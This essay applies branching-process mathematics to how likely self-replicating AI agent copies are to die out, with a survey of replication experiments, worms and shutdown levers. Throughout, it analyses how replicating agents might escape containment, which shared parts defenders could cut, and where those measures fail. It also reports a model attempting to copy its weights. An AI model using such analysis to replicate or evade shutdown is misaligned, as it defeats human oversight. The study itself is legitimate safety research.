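# Shared fates of identical AI copies and the probability that they die out

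## Extinction probability when every copy lives or dies on its own

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Some agents can start other agents like themselves, and a group of such agents behaves like a small population. It gains a member when an agent starts another, and loses one when an agent runs out of computing budget, loses access to a machine, or is noticed and shut down by someone. A small population can die out through bad luck even if it grows on average. The branching process, an old tool from probability theory, is used to calculate how likely that is, and papers about AI agents now use its formulas.

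Suppose ten copies of an agent are running, and each can set up more agents like itself. A copy's line dies out when the copy and all its descendants have disappeared. The textbook method for calculating the probability that all ten lines eventually die out is to find the probability for one line and raise it to the tenth power. The second step is valid only if the copies' fates are independent, which is an odd thing to assume about ten instances of the same program. Any correction still starts from this calculation.

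### One copy and its descendants

In Victorian England, Francis Galton wanted to know whether prominent families were dying out because they had become less fertile. Corral and Font-Clos (2012) recount in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* that he devised a null model in which each man has a random number of sons, failed to solve it, and took it to the mathematician Henry William Watson. In a Galton–Watson process, as it is now called, every individual draws its number of offspring from the same probability distribution, independently of the others. Researchers have since used the process to model bacteria, neutrons in a chain reaction, and patches of a geological fault that make each other slip.

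That set of probabilities is the offspring distribution: p₀ is the probability that a copy produces no new copies, p₁ that it produces one, p₂ that it produces two, and so on. The average number is the offspring mean, m = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + … . Time runs in generations, and by convention an individual produces its offspring and then leaves the count. (If a copy goes on running after it has set up others, one can count it among its own offspring.)

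Suppose each copy makes two attempts to set up another, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.55. Both fail with probability 0.45² = 0.2025, exactly one succeeds with probability 0.495, and both succeed with probability 0.3025. The mean number of offspring is m = 2 × 0.55 = 1.1. The expected number of copies therefore grows by 10% a generation, and ten founders (copies present at the start) have on average about 26 descendants running in the tenth generation.

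The average conceals a good deal, since a fifth of all copies produce nothing. Write q for the extinction probability, the probability that one founder and all its descendants eventually disappear. Sawaya and Klaere (2012), in *Extinction in a branching process*, derive it by looking only at the founder's own offspring. With probability p₀ there are none and the line is over. With probability p₁ there is one, whose line must then die out in its turn, which happens with probability q. With probability p₂ there are two, and both their lines must die out, which happens with probability q². Adding up the cases gives

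q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

The right-hand side is the offspring generating function, G(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + … , evaluated at s = q, so the equation to solve is q = G(q).

The extinction probability is the smallest solution of G(s) = s between 0 and 1. The probability that the line has ended after one generation is G(0) = p₀, the probability that it has ended after two is G(G(0)), and so on. These probabilities rise from zero and converge to the smallest solution. If m is 1 or less, that solution is 1 and extinction is certain, except in the trivial case where every copy produces exactly one successor. If m is above 1, the smallest solution is less than 1 and the line has some chance of lasting for ever. Because the offspring probabilities add up to one, 1 is always a solution, and Watson wrongly concluded from this that every family dies out, however many sons its members have. Irénée-Jules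 Bienaymé had stated the theorem correctly some thirty years earlier, but neither Watson nor Galton knew of it.

For two attempts at 0.55 each, G(s) = (0.45 + 0.55s)², and the equation q = G(q) is a quadratic with the solutions 1 and (0.45/0.55)². The extinction probability is the smaller solution, q = 0.669. For any success probability p above one half, Corral and Font-Clos obtain ((1 − p)/p)². A line that starts with one copy and grows by an average of 10% a generation therefore has about a two-in-three chance of dying out. Much of this risk comes early. Iterating G from zero gives a 20% probability that the line has ended after one generation, 48% after five and 58% after ten. The remaining nine percentage points are spread over all later generations.

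### Ten founders

A population that starts from n founders dies out only if all n lines do. If the lines are independent and each dies out with probability q, the probability that they all die out is the product of the separate probabilities, qⁿ. Sawaya and Klaere use this independence rule to justify solving the problem for one founder and then multiplying to get the answer for larger starting populations. *Probabilistic proof for non-survival at criticality* (2022) expresses the underlying structure in terms of sums. Adding the sizes of k independent Galton–Watson processes that each begin with one individual gives a Galton–Watson process that begins with k.

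For the two-attempt copy the rule gives the following.

| Founders | Probability that every line dies out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% |
| 2 | 44.8% |
| 5 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

The chance that all ten copies die out is therefore 1.8%. Each additional founder reduces the remaining chance of extinction by a third, so with fifty founders it is around two in a billion. That figure is not credible for real software, because an event that destroys all the copies together could be very unlikely and still be far more probable than fifty founders' lines dying out independently.

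The calculation assumes independence in two places. The final step multiplies the founders' extinction probabilities together. The equation for q also relies on independence, because the term p₂q² multiplies the extinction probabilities of two siblings' lines, and the higher terms do the same for more siblings. If the fates of copies are linked, the value 0.669 may therefore be wrong even before it is raised to a power.

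### The same rule in papers on AI agents

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) contains the closest match to the running example. It is a single-author preprint from September 2026, mostly about how to contain networks whose connections change, but one part treats an agent that can spawn other agents with the same tools. Each agent makes b attempts to spawn another, and the harness (the software around the model that carries out or refuses its requests) approves each attempt independently with probability p. Each agent therefore spawns m = bp new agents on average, and the population has a positive chance of growing without limit once p exceeds 1/b. An operator can exceed this threshold while refusing most requests. With eight attempts per agent, for example, approving one in seven is enough.

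Takashita simulated the process and counted a run as an escape when it reached 100,000 agents. With two attempts per copy at p = 0.55, 32.9% of runs escaped, compared with the predicted 33.1% (1 − q). Other settings matched the predictions about as well.

| Attempts per agent | Approval probability | m | Escape, simulated | Escape, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.550 | 1.1 | 0.329 | 0.331 |
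| 4 | 0.275 | 1.1 | 0.228 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 0.138 | 1.1 | 0.209 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.5 | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.720 | 0.710 |
| 8 | 0.188 | 1.5 | 0.651 | 0.641 |

The preprint has a small error at m = 1, where it lists predicted escape probabilities of 1% to 2% although the exact value is zero. Iterating G about two hundred times and stopping gives roughly the same figures, so they look like the result of a numerical shortcut rather than a mistake in the theory.

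Approvals are independent in both the simulation and the formula, so their agreement confirms the algebra and the code but is not evidence that real approvals are independent. Takashita acknowledges this assumption and gives a case that violates it, a harness that remembers its refusals. A harness with a fixed written policy would also violate it, since identical requests from identical agents would tend to get identical answers.

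The preprint also proposes a limit on the total number of agent activations. With m = 2, about 90% of runs escaped without a limit, and none did under a cap of 4,096 activations. An escape means reaching 100,000 agents, so a capped run could hardly have escaped. The cap's more interesting effect is that the lineages' fates are no longer independent, because they all draw on one budget and growth in one lineage uses up activations that another would need.

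*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to malicious tools rather than whole agents. It studies coding agents that keep a library of tools they have written themselves, and counts the malicious tools that an agent writes after seeing an earlier malicious one. Each such tool may lead to more in later rounds, so the tools form lineages. The paper takes the extinction probability of a single lineage to be the smallest solution of the generating-function equation, and for several lineages it raises that probability to the power of the number of lineages at the start. The paper states that this assumes the same rates for every malicious tool and in every round.

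Unlike Takashita, Wu and colleagues had data that could test the assumption, and it failed. From measured rates of retrieval, copying and persistence, they calculated an offspring mean for each of six language models. All six values were above 1, ranging from 1.30 to 7.33. Over five rounds, observed growth per round ranged from 0.46 to 1.15, and the infection shrank for four of the six models. They describe the overshoot as roughly tenfold, though the ratios of their printed values lie between 1.5 and 12, mostly below 7. They attribute it to competition. An agent looks at only a few library entries per task, so malicious tools that are each easy to find when alone in the library crowd one another out, or lose their places to other entries, once the library fills up. With two of the models, the agents retrieved none of their own malicious tools in 765 opportunities. This mechanism has no obvious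 counterpart among copies running on separate machines, but the result shows that a branching calculation can be far off when its inputs come from individuals measured one at a time.

An extinction probability does not appear at all in the model by Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, who published in October 2026 and call their work a toy theory that is not meant to yield precise predictions. They follow the expected number of active agents, N. In the version without cooperation,

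τ dN/dt = N(κa − μ),

where τ is the average duration of an attempt to add agents, a the probability that one agent's attempt succeeds, κ the average number of agents added by a success, and μ the fraction of existing agents lost during one such interval. The population grows exponentially if κa exceeds μ and shrinks exponentially if it does not. Starting with more agents scales everything up and changes nothing else.

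An equation for expected numbers may be enough for a large population, but for ten copies, or one, it leaves out the probability of extinction. With positive expected growth, the equation has a single founder multiplying smoothly from the start, while the branching process gives a founder with m = 1.1 a 67% chance of leaving no descendants. The equation also doesn't distinguish between separate and simultaneous losses. A loss fraction of 10% per interval could mean that each copy separately has a one-in-ten chance of removal, or that all of them vanish at once in one interval out of ten. The expected numbers are equal, but with ten copies and no additions, the probability that none is left after one interval is one in ten billion in the first case and one in ten in the second.

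Crawley and Tanaka argue that a constant loss fraction fairly describes budgets that run out, credentials that expire at a steady rate, and a chance of discovery that does not depend on the number of copies. They suggest extending the model with a loss fraction μ(N) that depends on population size for cases in which larger populations attract more detection.

They have already dropped the assumption of independence for growth. In their cooperative version, all N agents work on one joint attempt, whose chance of success rises with N, and a success adds agents in proportion to N. This creates a critical population size, which doesn't exist when agents act separately. In their example, 16 agents have a 10% chance of success but would need 20% to replace losses, so their number falls, while a population of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. If agents do cooperate this way, the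 formula qⁿ fails even when nobody removes any agents, because a founder's prospects depend on how many others there are.

### What "independent" refers to

The word covers several different claims in this literature, and they do not stand or fall together.

The theory allows the two attempts made by one copy to depend on each other. If they always succeed or fail together, perhaps because both need the same stolen password to still work, the copy produces two offspring with probability 0.55 and none with probability 0.45. The mean is still 1.1, but q rises to 0.45/0.55 = 0.818, and the chance that ten founders all die out rises from 1.8% to 13.4%. The rule qⁿ still holds with the new q. Sawaya and Klaere show that this all-or-nothing pattern gives the highest extinction probability possible for a given mean and a given maximum number of offspring. By contrast, a copy that produces one successor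 with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1 also has a mean of 1.1, but its line can never die out.

The variance of the offspring number, σ², accounts for most of the difference. Corral and Font-Clos show that when m is just above 1, a line survives with a probability of about 2(m − 1)/σ². Tying the two attempts together doubles σ² from 0.495 to 0.99 and lowers survival from 33% to 18%, slightly less than the halving the formula predicts. Higher variance also explains why Takashita's agents with eight attempts escape less often than those with two, although m is 1.1 for both. A large enough variance makes extinction likely even when m is above 1. If each copy has about a 1 in 91 chance of producing a hundred others and otherwise produces none, m is still 1.1, but the lines of ten founders all die out with a probability of about 98%.

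The multiplication in qⁿ also requires the lineages to be independent. *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2010) defines a branching process as a population of identical individuals, each of which produces offspring independently of the rest. "Identical" here means only that all individuals have the same offspring distribution, so they can still be independent, like ten dice of the same make. Copies of an agent are identical in a much stronger sense because they run the same code. If one fails because of something in the code, the others are exposed to the same failure, which is a reason to doubt that their lineages are independent.

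Conditions may also change over time. For example, defences may improve from one month to the next, so that later copies face worse odds than earlier ones. Probabilists model this as a branching process in a varying environment, in which the offspring distribution changes from generation to generation, as in *An unexpected connection between branching processes and optimal stopping*. If the changes follow a fixed schedule, the independence rule still holds. Suppose the founders' attempts succeed with probability 0.45 and all later attempts with probability 0.55. The extinction probability is then (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.669)² = 0.725 for one founder and 0.725¹⁰, or 4.0%, for ten. But if all the copies will face the same conditions and nobody knows in advance what those will be, the uncertainty makes the lineages dependent. The rule then applies only within each possible course of events, so q has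 to be raised to the tenth power for each course before averaging over them.

A shared removal is a single event that can remove many copies at once, such as a provider withdrawing access to all of them. It may leave each parent's two attempts independent of each other, and its timing may be unrelated to earlier removals, but it still makes lineages dependent on one another. Extinction probabilities therefore can't be multiplied across founders, as in qⁿ, or across siblings, as in q = G(q).

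## List what the copies share

Whether one event can remove many copies at once depends on what the copies have in common. The argument that it can has three premises:

1. The copies share parts, such as a model, a surrounding program or an account with one provider.
2. Some actions by defenders work on a shared part and therefore reach every copy that has it.
3. Someone is fairly likely to take such an action while most copies still have the part.

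If all of this is true, removals come in clusters, and the probability that every line dies out is higher than qⁿ. To calculate it, we raise q to the nth power for each set of circumstances that all copies might face, such as a provider withdrawing access, and then average the results. The average of an nth power is never smaller than the nth power of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality), and for two or more founders the two are equal only if q is the same in all circumstances. Competition, as under Takashita's cap on activations, can lower the probability, because the end of one line leaves more activations for the others.

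*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case of a shared weakness. Worms such as WannaCry relied on vulnerabilities chosen in advance, so patching those vulnerabilities can halt them. The paper's experimental worm instead works out a separate attack for each machine. It also runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the machines it takes over, so refusals and rate limits at commercial AI companies don't affect it.

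In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that a spreading agent would have "no single off switch". The post *Personality self-replicators* comes closest to the argument for shared fates. Its author expects early self-copying agents to depend on a few companies' models, which would give those companies a powerful way to intervene. A commenter replies that shutdown becomes very hard once the population is diverse enough.

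The absence of an off switch rules out only one kind of shared removal, because copies without one can still run the same model file, enter through the same flaw and leave the same traces. But a shared weakness leads to a shared removal only if somebody can act on it in many places. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that dividing up networks, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching still break the adaptive worm's paths. Each network's administrator mostly takes these measures separately, so the measures may remove many copies without removing them together.

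### What the replication experiments copied

RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's parameters, replicating onto new computers, and remaining on them. It tests these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 families. The best models of the time did well at obtaining computing power but poorly at replicating onto it or keeping their access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the benchmark, cautioned that a model able to do every part might still fail to complete the whole process.

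Researchers at Fudan University tested the steps of self-copying together, but did not include breaking into another computer. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* reports that in their first paper, two open-weight models made running copies of themselves on a separate filesystem in 50% and 90% of trials. The post also reports gaps in the paper's statistics. According to Air and colleagues, a smaller model reached 70% in a later paper by Pan and colleagues (2025), but the agent had direct access to the target.

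Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the break-in. Each run used two simulated machines, one with the agent and one with a web application that had a single easy vulnerability and no defences. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in, extract login details and have a helper agent install a copy. The application contained the login details, which is rare in practice. The agent had to transfer the model's parameters (about 119 GB for the largest model), its harness and its prompt. The new copy also needed software to run the model and a machine with suitable graphics processors. A run succeeded when the new copy answered requests.

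The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs. In the other 47, it gained full control of the target in 30, started the helper in 15, found the model files in 12, and transferred them and had a working copy in nine. Most failures in those 47 runs therefore came after the break-in. Copies could make further copies, but at lower rates. The second step succeeded in 9% of runs, and the third in 6% of non-refusing runs. At 9% per attempt, a copy would need about twelve attempts for its offspring mean m to exceed 1, even against targets this easy.

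In a separate demonstration, a smaller Qwen model started from one prompt and passed from machine to machine through three break-ins in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers had rented the machines and set each one up to find the next.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took the same test, but they installed Qwen because neither has access to its own parameters. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. That rate applies only to the first step, because the installed Qwen would have to make any further copies, at its own success rate.

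Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a larger network, an isolated one of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that over fifteen seven-day experiments, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached up to seven generations. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, multiplies the success rates for finding a vulnerability (about 80%), exploiting it (53%) and replicating with ready-made helper tools (88%) to get a rate of about 37% for a full attack. The worm still reached 62% of the machines on average, presumably because it could try again after a failure.

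The most recent experiments come from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from replicating across cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware describes the tests in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate test, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen Android TV boxes at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. An agent moved from one device to another only in the replication test, which used eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud.

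That agent used GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. Because of its size, the model ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

The researchers also helped considerably by removing the need for a break-in. They left a debugging port open without authentication, and the Russian news report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) says they left out the break-in deliberately. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) relays their statement that this makes the results an upper bound, and quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Critics collected in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object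 that a test with the controlling model running elsewhere does not show self-replication at all. They are right about what happened in the test, but Zhou and Freeman's claim is a forecast about smaller models.

| Experiment | Model in control | Model it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Help supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | The same | 70% | Direct access to the target |
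| Air and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | The same | 9 of 47 | Named, easy target; login details in the application |
| Air and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | The same | 16 of 48 | As above |
| Air and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | As above |
| Air and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | As above |
| Guan and colleagues | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, on some machines | 20.4 of 33 machines on average | Vulnerable network; replication tools |
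| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials, 7 in the other | Open port; no break-in |

### Three kinds of copy

A hosted copy's program runs on some machine, but its decisions come from a model on a provider's servers. When the provider withdraws access, the copy stops, wherever its program is running. A weight-carrying copy keeps the model's parameters on machines it controls. This is possible because users can download open-weight models, modify them and run them without a commercial provider, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes. In most of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the new copy received everything from its parent and afterwards depended on no outside service.

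*Personality self-replicators* deals with small agents whose identity is stored in a handful of text files by software such as OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. Anyone can download the program from a public repository, and the model can stay with a commercial provider, so copying an agent takes little more than setting up the program and transferring the files. Such an agent is a hosted copy, but a commenter notes that it can change models almost as easily as it changes prompts.

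The effect of a provider's withdrawal therefore depends on the alternatives. The post's author, writing around the time of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), thought that open models were still too poor at long tasks to be a good substitute. That may already be out of date, because by June, according to Axios, GLM-5.2 had matched leading US models in two outside evaluations of cybersecurity skills.

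An experiment may also use a different kind of copy from the threat it represents. Zhou and Freeman stress that a replicator carrying its own weights would have no central point to shut off. In their replication test, however, the agents depended on the one server with GLM-5.2, and switching it off would have stopped the spread on all eight devices. Guan and colleagues' worm falls between these two cases. Infected machines with graphics processors can run the model for those without, so losing one capable machine could cut off several copies at once.

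### Fixes, detection rules and provider policies

A fix disables something by changing a program or a machine. A detection rule identifies copies, but someone still has to act on the alarm. A provider policy withdraws a service. Each can affect the copy itself, its host machine or the resources it needs.

| Shared part | Action | What it hits | What limits its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Policy: the provider withdraws the model, or a repository deletes the file | A hosted copy; for weight-carrying copies, only one source of new ones | Parameters already stored elsewhere still work |
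| Surrounding program | Fix: the maintainers change it | The copy | Copies that keep the old version |
| Route of entry | Fix: owners patch a flaw or close a port | The host machine, mostly before a copy arrives | Unpatched machines, other routes, copies already inside |
| Credentials and accounts | Policy: the issuer revokes them | Resources; a hosted copy stops without them | Separate accounts and other providers |
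| Hosting and payment | Policy: a company ends a rental, refuses payment or isolates a network | The host machine or the money for it | The company's own customers |
| Network traces | Detection rule | The host machine, once someone acts | Unmonitored networks and similar legitimate traffic |
| Message boards or notes | Policy: the operator closes the board; detection rule: someone traces its users | A resource, or the copies that use it | Copies that can work without it |
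| Behavioural dispositions | Fix: the provider retrains the model; detection rule: someone looks for the behaviour | The copy | Stored parameters, and differences between runs |

**Model parameters** are the most obvious thing copies share, but for weight-carrying copies they are surprisingly hard to act on. Nobody can retrain a model on someone else's machine. A public repository can stop distributing the model, but that would have affected only the minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs in which the agent downloaded the parameters instead of taking them from the parent. For hosted models, a policy may apply to users rather than copies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes one such case, in which the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models.

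A flaw in the **surrounding program** can link copies' fates even when no defender acts. Air and colleagues attributed most failures after the helper agent had started to transfers that timed out or to the model running out of room for its working text. Ten copies with the same time limit and the same slow connection could all fail for the same reason. A maintainer who noticed the misuse could also change the program, but the change would affect only copies that fetch the new version.

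A patch to the **route of entry** usually prevents new copies without affecting existing ones, so it belongs in the offspring distribution. It can still determine whether the population survives. In the earlier two-attempt example, blocking one in ten of the otherwise successful attempts lowers m from 1.1 to 0.99, so every line eventually dies out, though slowly.

It therefore matters how often an agent can find another way in. The adaptive worm used public advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training had ended. The Qwen model in the three-step demonstration used a different vulnerability at each step, so no single patch would have closed all three. But each target had only one flaw, so patching any of them would have broken the chain at that point. For household devices, *Anthropic предупреждает* mentions a ban on default passwords, a broader measure that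 is already law in the United Kingdom. The ban helps only where manufacturers comply, and it doesn't protect devices that are vulnerable in some other way.

**Credentials and accounts** give a provider its most direct way to remove copies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company disrupts malicious operations, uses what it learns to strengthen its safeguards, and shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. A case that starts with a few accounts can therefore lead to a rule that covers many, including some at other companies. Stolen logins may be less of a shared weakness, since every target in the three-step demonstration had its own login and revoking one would not have affected the others.

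**Hosting and payment** can be shared even by copies in different countries. The machines in that demonstration stood in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, but the American and Finnish ones came from the same company, which could have removed half of the machines with one decision. Payment matters most for agents that use expensive hosted models. A commenter on *Personality self-replicators* doubts that scams bring in enough money to support many of them. Agents don't pay for household devices they seize, but *Anthropic предупреждает* notes that internet providers can isolate infected networks.

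One copy may also need several hosts. Tom's Hardware reports Zhou and Freeman's estimate that two million infected TV boxes, at fifteen per copy, would support about 133,000 copies. If each box independently stays available with probability 0.99, all fifteen stay available with probability 0.86. Losing 1% of the boxes would therefore disable about 14% of the copies, unless they can replace missing boxes.

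Copies that differ in their details may still leave similar **network traces**. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new model-serving processes and network scanning. They add that these signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies that work with AI routinely move large models and start such processes. According to Tom's Hardware, a model split across household devices would be very easy to notice because of the traffic between its parts. However, someone would have to monitor that traffic, and few people do so for devices such as a TV box.

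Slower copying gives defenders more time to turn the discovery of one copy into a rule before there are many copies to find. Air and colleagues' copies took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Anthropic estimates that setting up the software alone on the TV boxes would take a 9-billion-parameter model 28 to 51 hours.

**Message boards and shared notes** are useful to the copies, but they also show which copies use them, so someone who reads a board may find them all. Closing a board may leave every copy running with less information, so the board is a common dependence only if the copies cannot work without it. Notes that parents pass to their offspring, as in one of Anthropic's experiments, have no central place to close.

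**Behavioural dispositions** are shared because training affects all copies of a model together. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, after training on documents saying that developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the figure was 0.5%. A provider could instead train every hosted copy to be less likely to replicate, but Air and colleagues point out that the owner of an open-weight model can undo such training. In both cases, training changes the probability of a behaviour, so two copies with the same probability may still act differently.

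### Identical parameters and different actions

A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore diverge, and they diverge further once they receive different inputs. RepliBench accounts for this by giving a model several attempts. Air and colleagues report that in 15 of the 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. For a single task with independent attempts, a success probability of about 7% per attempt is enough for an even chance of at least one success in ten.

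Air and colleagues have the most data on replication itself. The largest Qwen model in their study refused in 62% of runs at the first step, in none of 114 at the second, and in 78% at the third. The model's parameters were the same throughout, but the targets differed, and the study used 22 versions of the prompt. Its overall rates therefore reflect both chance and differences in wording and circumstances.

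The probability of extinction depends heavily on whether the copies' outcomes are independent. Suppose ten copies each have a 19% chance of making another, the rate at the first step. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 12%. If the wording of the prompt decides the outcome and all ten have the same prompt, it is 81%. A shared prompt is a realistic possibility, since each copy in the three-step demonstration passed the original prompt to the next. Telling the two cases apart would require repeating the same prompt on the same target many times and reporting the results separately.

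Air and colleagues also argue that differences between copies make them harder to detect. Across runs, the agents transferred files by several methods and set up the new copies with different folders, start-up scripts and configuration formats. According to the paper, the agents chose their own methods, but the researchers also varied folder paths, start-up scripts and transfer methods between experiments, so some of this diversity may have come from the researchers. A detection rule that flags a new model server on a machine that never had one would not depend on any of these details.

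Anthropic's five trials with GLM-5.2 are a cleaner comparison, though a very small one. Four trials reached all eight devices and the fifth missed one, which suggests that copies behave consistently, with some variation. According to The Minimal Atoms, a Telegram channel, another Anthropic paper from 2026 found that models become less predictable the longer they reason. The channel also links to a criticism that the paper overstates its case. If the finding holds, copies would act less alike on long tasks than short tests suggest.

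Different instructions can set copies against each other. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports on an experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model worked on a shared program with competing objectives and ended up deploying self-replicating malware against one another. All three still had the same parameters, and a provider could have stopped them all with one decision.

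A shared tendency may also show up too rarely for a detection rule to catch many copies. Anthropic found three cybersecurity incidents in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from its evaluations, and later found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. The models and tasks varied, so these counts don't give any one model's probability of misbehaving. But a rule triggered only by behaviour this rare would catch few copies in a short time.

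Suppose a copy often shows some recognisable behaviour, with probability p on each occasion, independently. A rule that never misses this behaviour catches the copy within k occasions with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.2, that is 89% after ten occasions. Differences between runs then mostly spread the detections out over time, which gives some copies a chance to produce offspring before they are caught. These differences don't delay the effect of losing a shared account, because that loss stops a hosted copy whatever it is doing.

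## Calculate the effect of one shared removal

The ordinary branching equation already covers a shared decision that affects only a single parent's attempts. A decision that removes every copy requires one extra term, and one that removes almost every copy requires a different formula. The mathematics is standard, but no published work appears to apply it to the extinction of AI copies, so the figures for such copies below are original calculations.

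### One decision for both of a parent's attempts

If one decision by the harness settles both of a parent's attempts in the running example, q rises from 0.669 to 0.818, as noted earlier. The generating function is then G(s) = 0.45 + 0.55s², and the equation q = G(q) rearranges to

0.55q² − q + 0.45 = (q − 1)(0.55q − 0.45) = 0.

The smaller solution is q = 0.45/0.55. For any success probability p above one half, the probability that one founder's line dies out is (1 − p)/p with tied attempts and the square of that with independent attempts. Two founders with tied attempts are therefore as likely to die out as one founder with independent attempts, and ten with tied attempts are as likely to die out as five with independent attempts.

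Partial sharing falls in between. If the harness rules on both requests together in a fraction w of cases and separately in the rest, then

q = (0.2025 + 0.2475w)/(0.3025 + 0.2475w).

At w = 0.5 this is 0.765, nearly two-thirds of the way from 0.669 to 0.818.

The threshold stays at m = 1. The expected number of offspring is 2p whether or not the attempts depend on each other, and (1 − p)/p drops below 1 exactly when 2p exceeds 1. The theorem behind the threshold, which *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits* (2015) also sets out, depends only on the offspring distribution. It therefore still applies when one copy's attempts share a fate, as long as each copy's number of offspring is independent of the other copies' numbers.

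The equation fails if siblings' offspring numbers depend on each other, for instance because two siblings use an account that their parent opened. *Branching processes in random environment with sibling dependence* (2018) cites work by Broberg on correlated reproduction among siblings and by Olofsson on local dependencies. If the dependence stops at siblings, one can treat each set of siblings as a single individual whose type is its size. The sets are then independent, so a branching process with several types applies.

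Wu and colleagues show that if each individual has on average ρ offspring, with ρ below 1, the probability that any are left after t generations is at most Z₀ρᵗ, where Z₀ is the number at the start. For ten copies with ρ = 0.9, the bound is 5.2% after fifty generations. The bound uses only the fact that the chance of having at least one copy left can't exceed the expected number left. It therefore holds however the copies' fates are linked, as long as each copy still averages ρ offspring given everything that has happened before.

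### One event for all copies

Now suppose that with probability c an event removes every running copy, and that nobody starts new ones afterwards. If the event happens, the population is extinct. If it doesn't, the n founders' lines are independent and all die out with probability qⁿ. Adding the two cases gives

probability of extinction = c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

With c = 0.3 and ten founders, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.018 = 31.3%.

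The date of the event doesn't appear in the formula, because a total removal ends the population whatever its size. The event may even depend on how the population is doing, provided c is defined as the probability of a total removal given that the population would otherwise have survived. With this definition, the formula can also be written as qⁿ + (1 − qⁿ)c. A population that dies out in its second generation may never prompt a provider to remove it, but it is extinct anyway, so the chance of removal matters only for populations that would have survived.

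For ten founders, the shared removal event raises the probability of extinction from the independence rule's 1.8% to 31.3%, partly because it adds a new danger and partly because all the founders face it together. To separate these effects, we can suppose that each founder's line has its own independent 30% chance of total removal, as if each family of copies had a different provider. A single line then dies out with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.669 = 0.769, the same as under the shared event, and all ten die out with probability 0.769¹⁰ = 7.2%. The added danger therefore accounts for the rise from 1.8% to 7.2%, and sharing it among all ten founders accounts for the rise from 7.2% to 31.3%.

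| Founders | No removal event | Separate 30% hazard for each line | One shared 30% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 44.8% | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 26.8% | 39.4% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 30.0% |

With one founder, shared and separate hazards give the same extinction probability because there are no other lines to affect. With twenty founders, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about sixty. Adding founders lowers qⁿ, the chance that all the lines fail by themselves, but a total removal ends every line at once, so the extinction probability can't fall below c. Separate hazards have no such floor because each extra founder is another chance for a line to survive.

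The closest published formula for AI agents concerns harm instead of extinction. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) studies an agent that creates helpers, some of which receive authority to take irreversible actions. Each authorised agent independently causes a catastrophe with probability p, and R(p) is the probability of at least one catastrophe in the whole tree of agents. Wang then adds a shared defect that occurs with probability γ and always causes a catastrophe. The total risk becomes γ + (1 − γ)R(p), which has the same form as the extinction formula.

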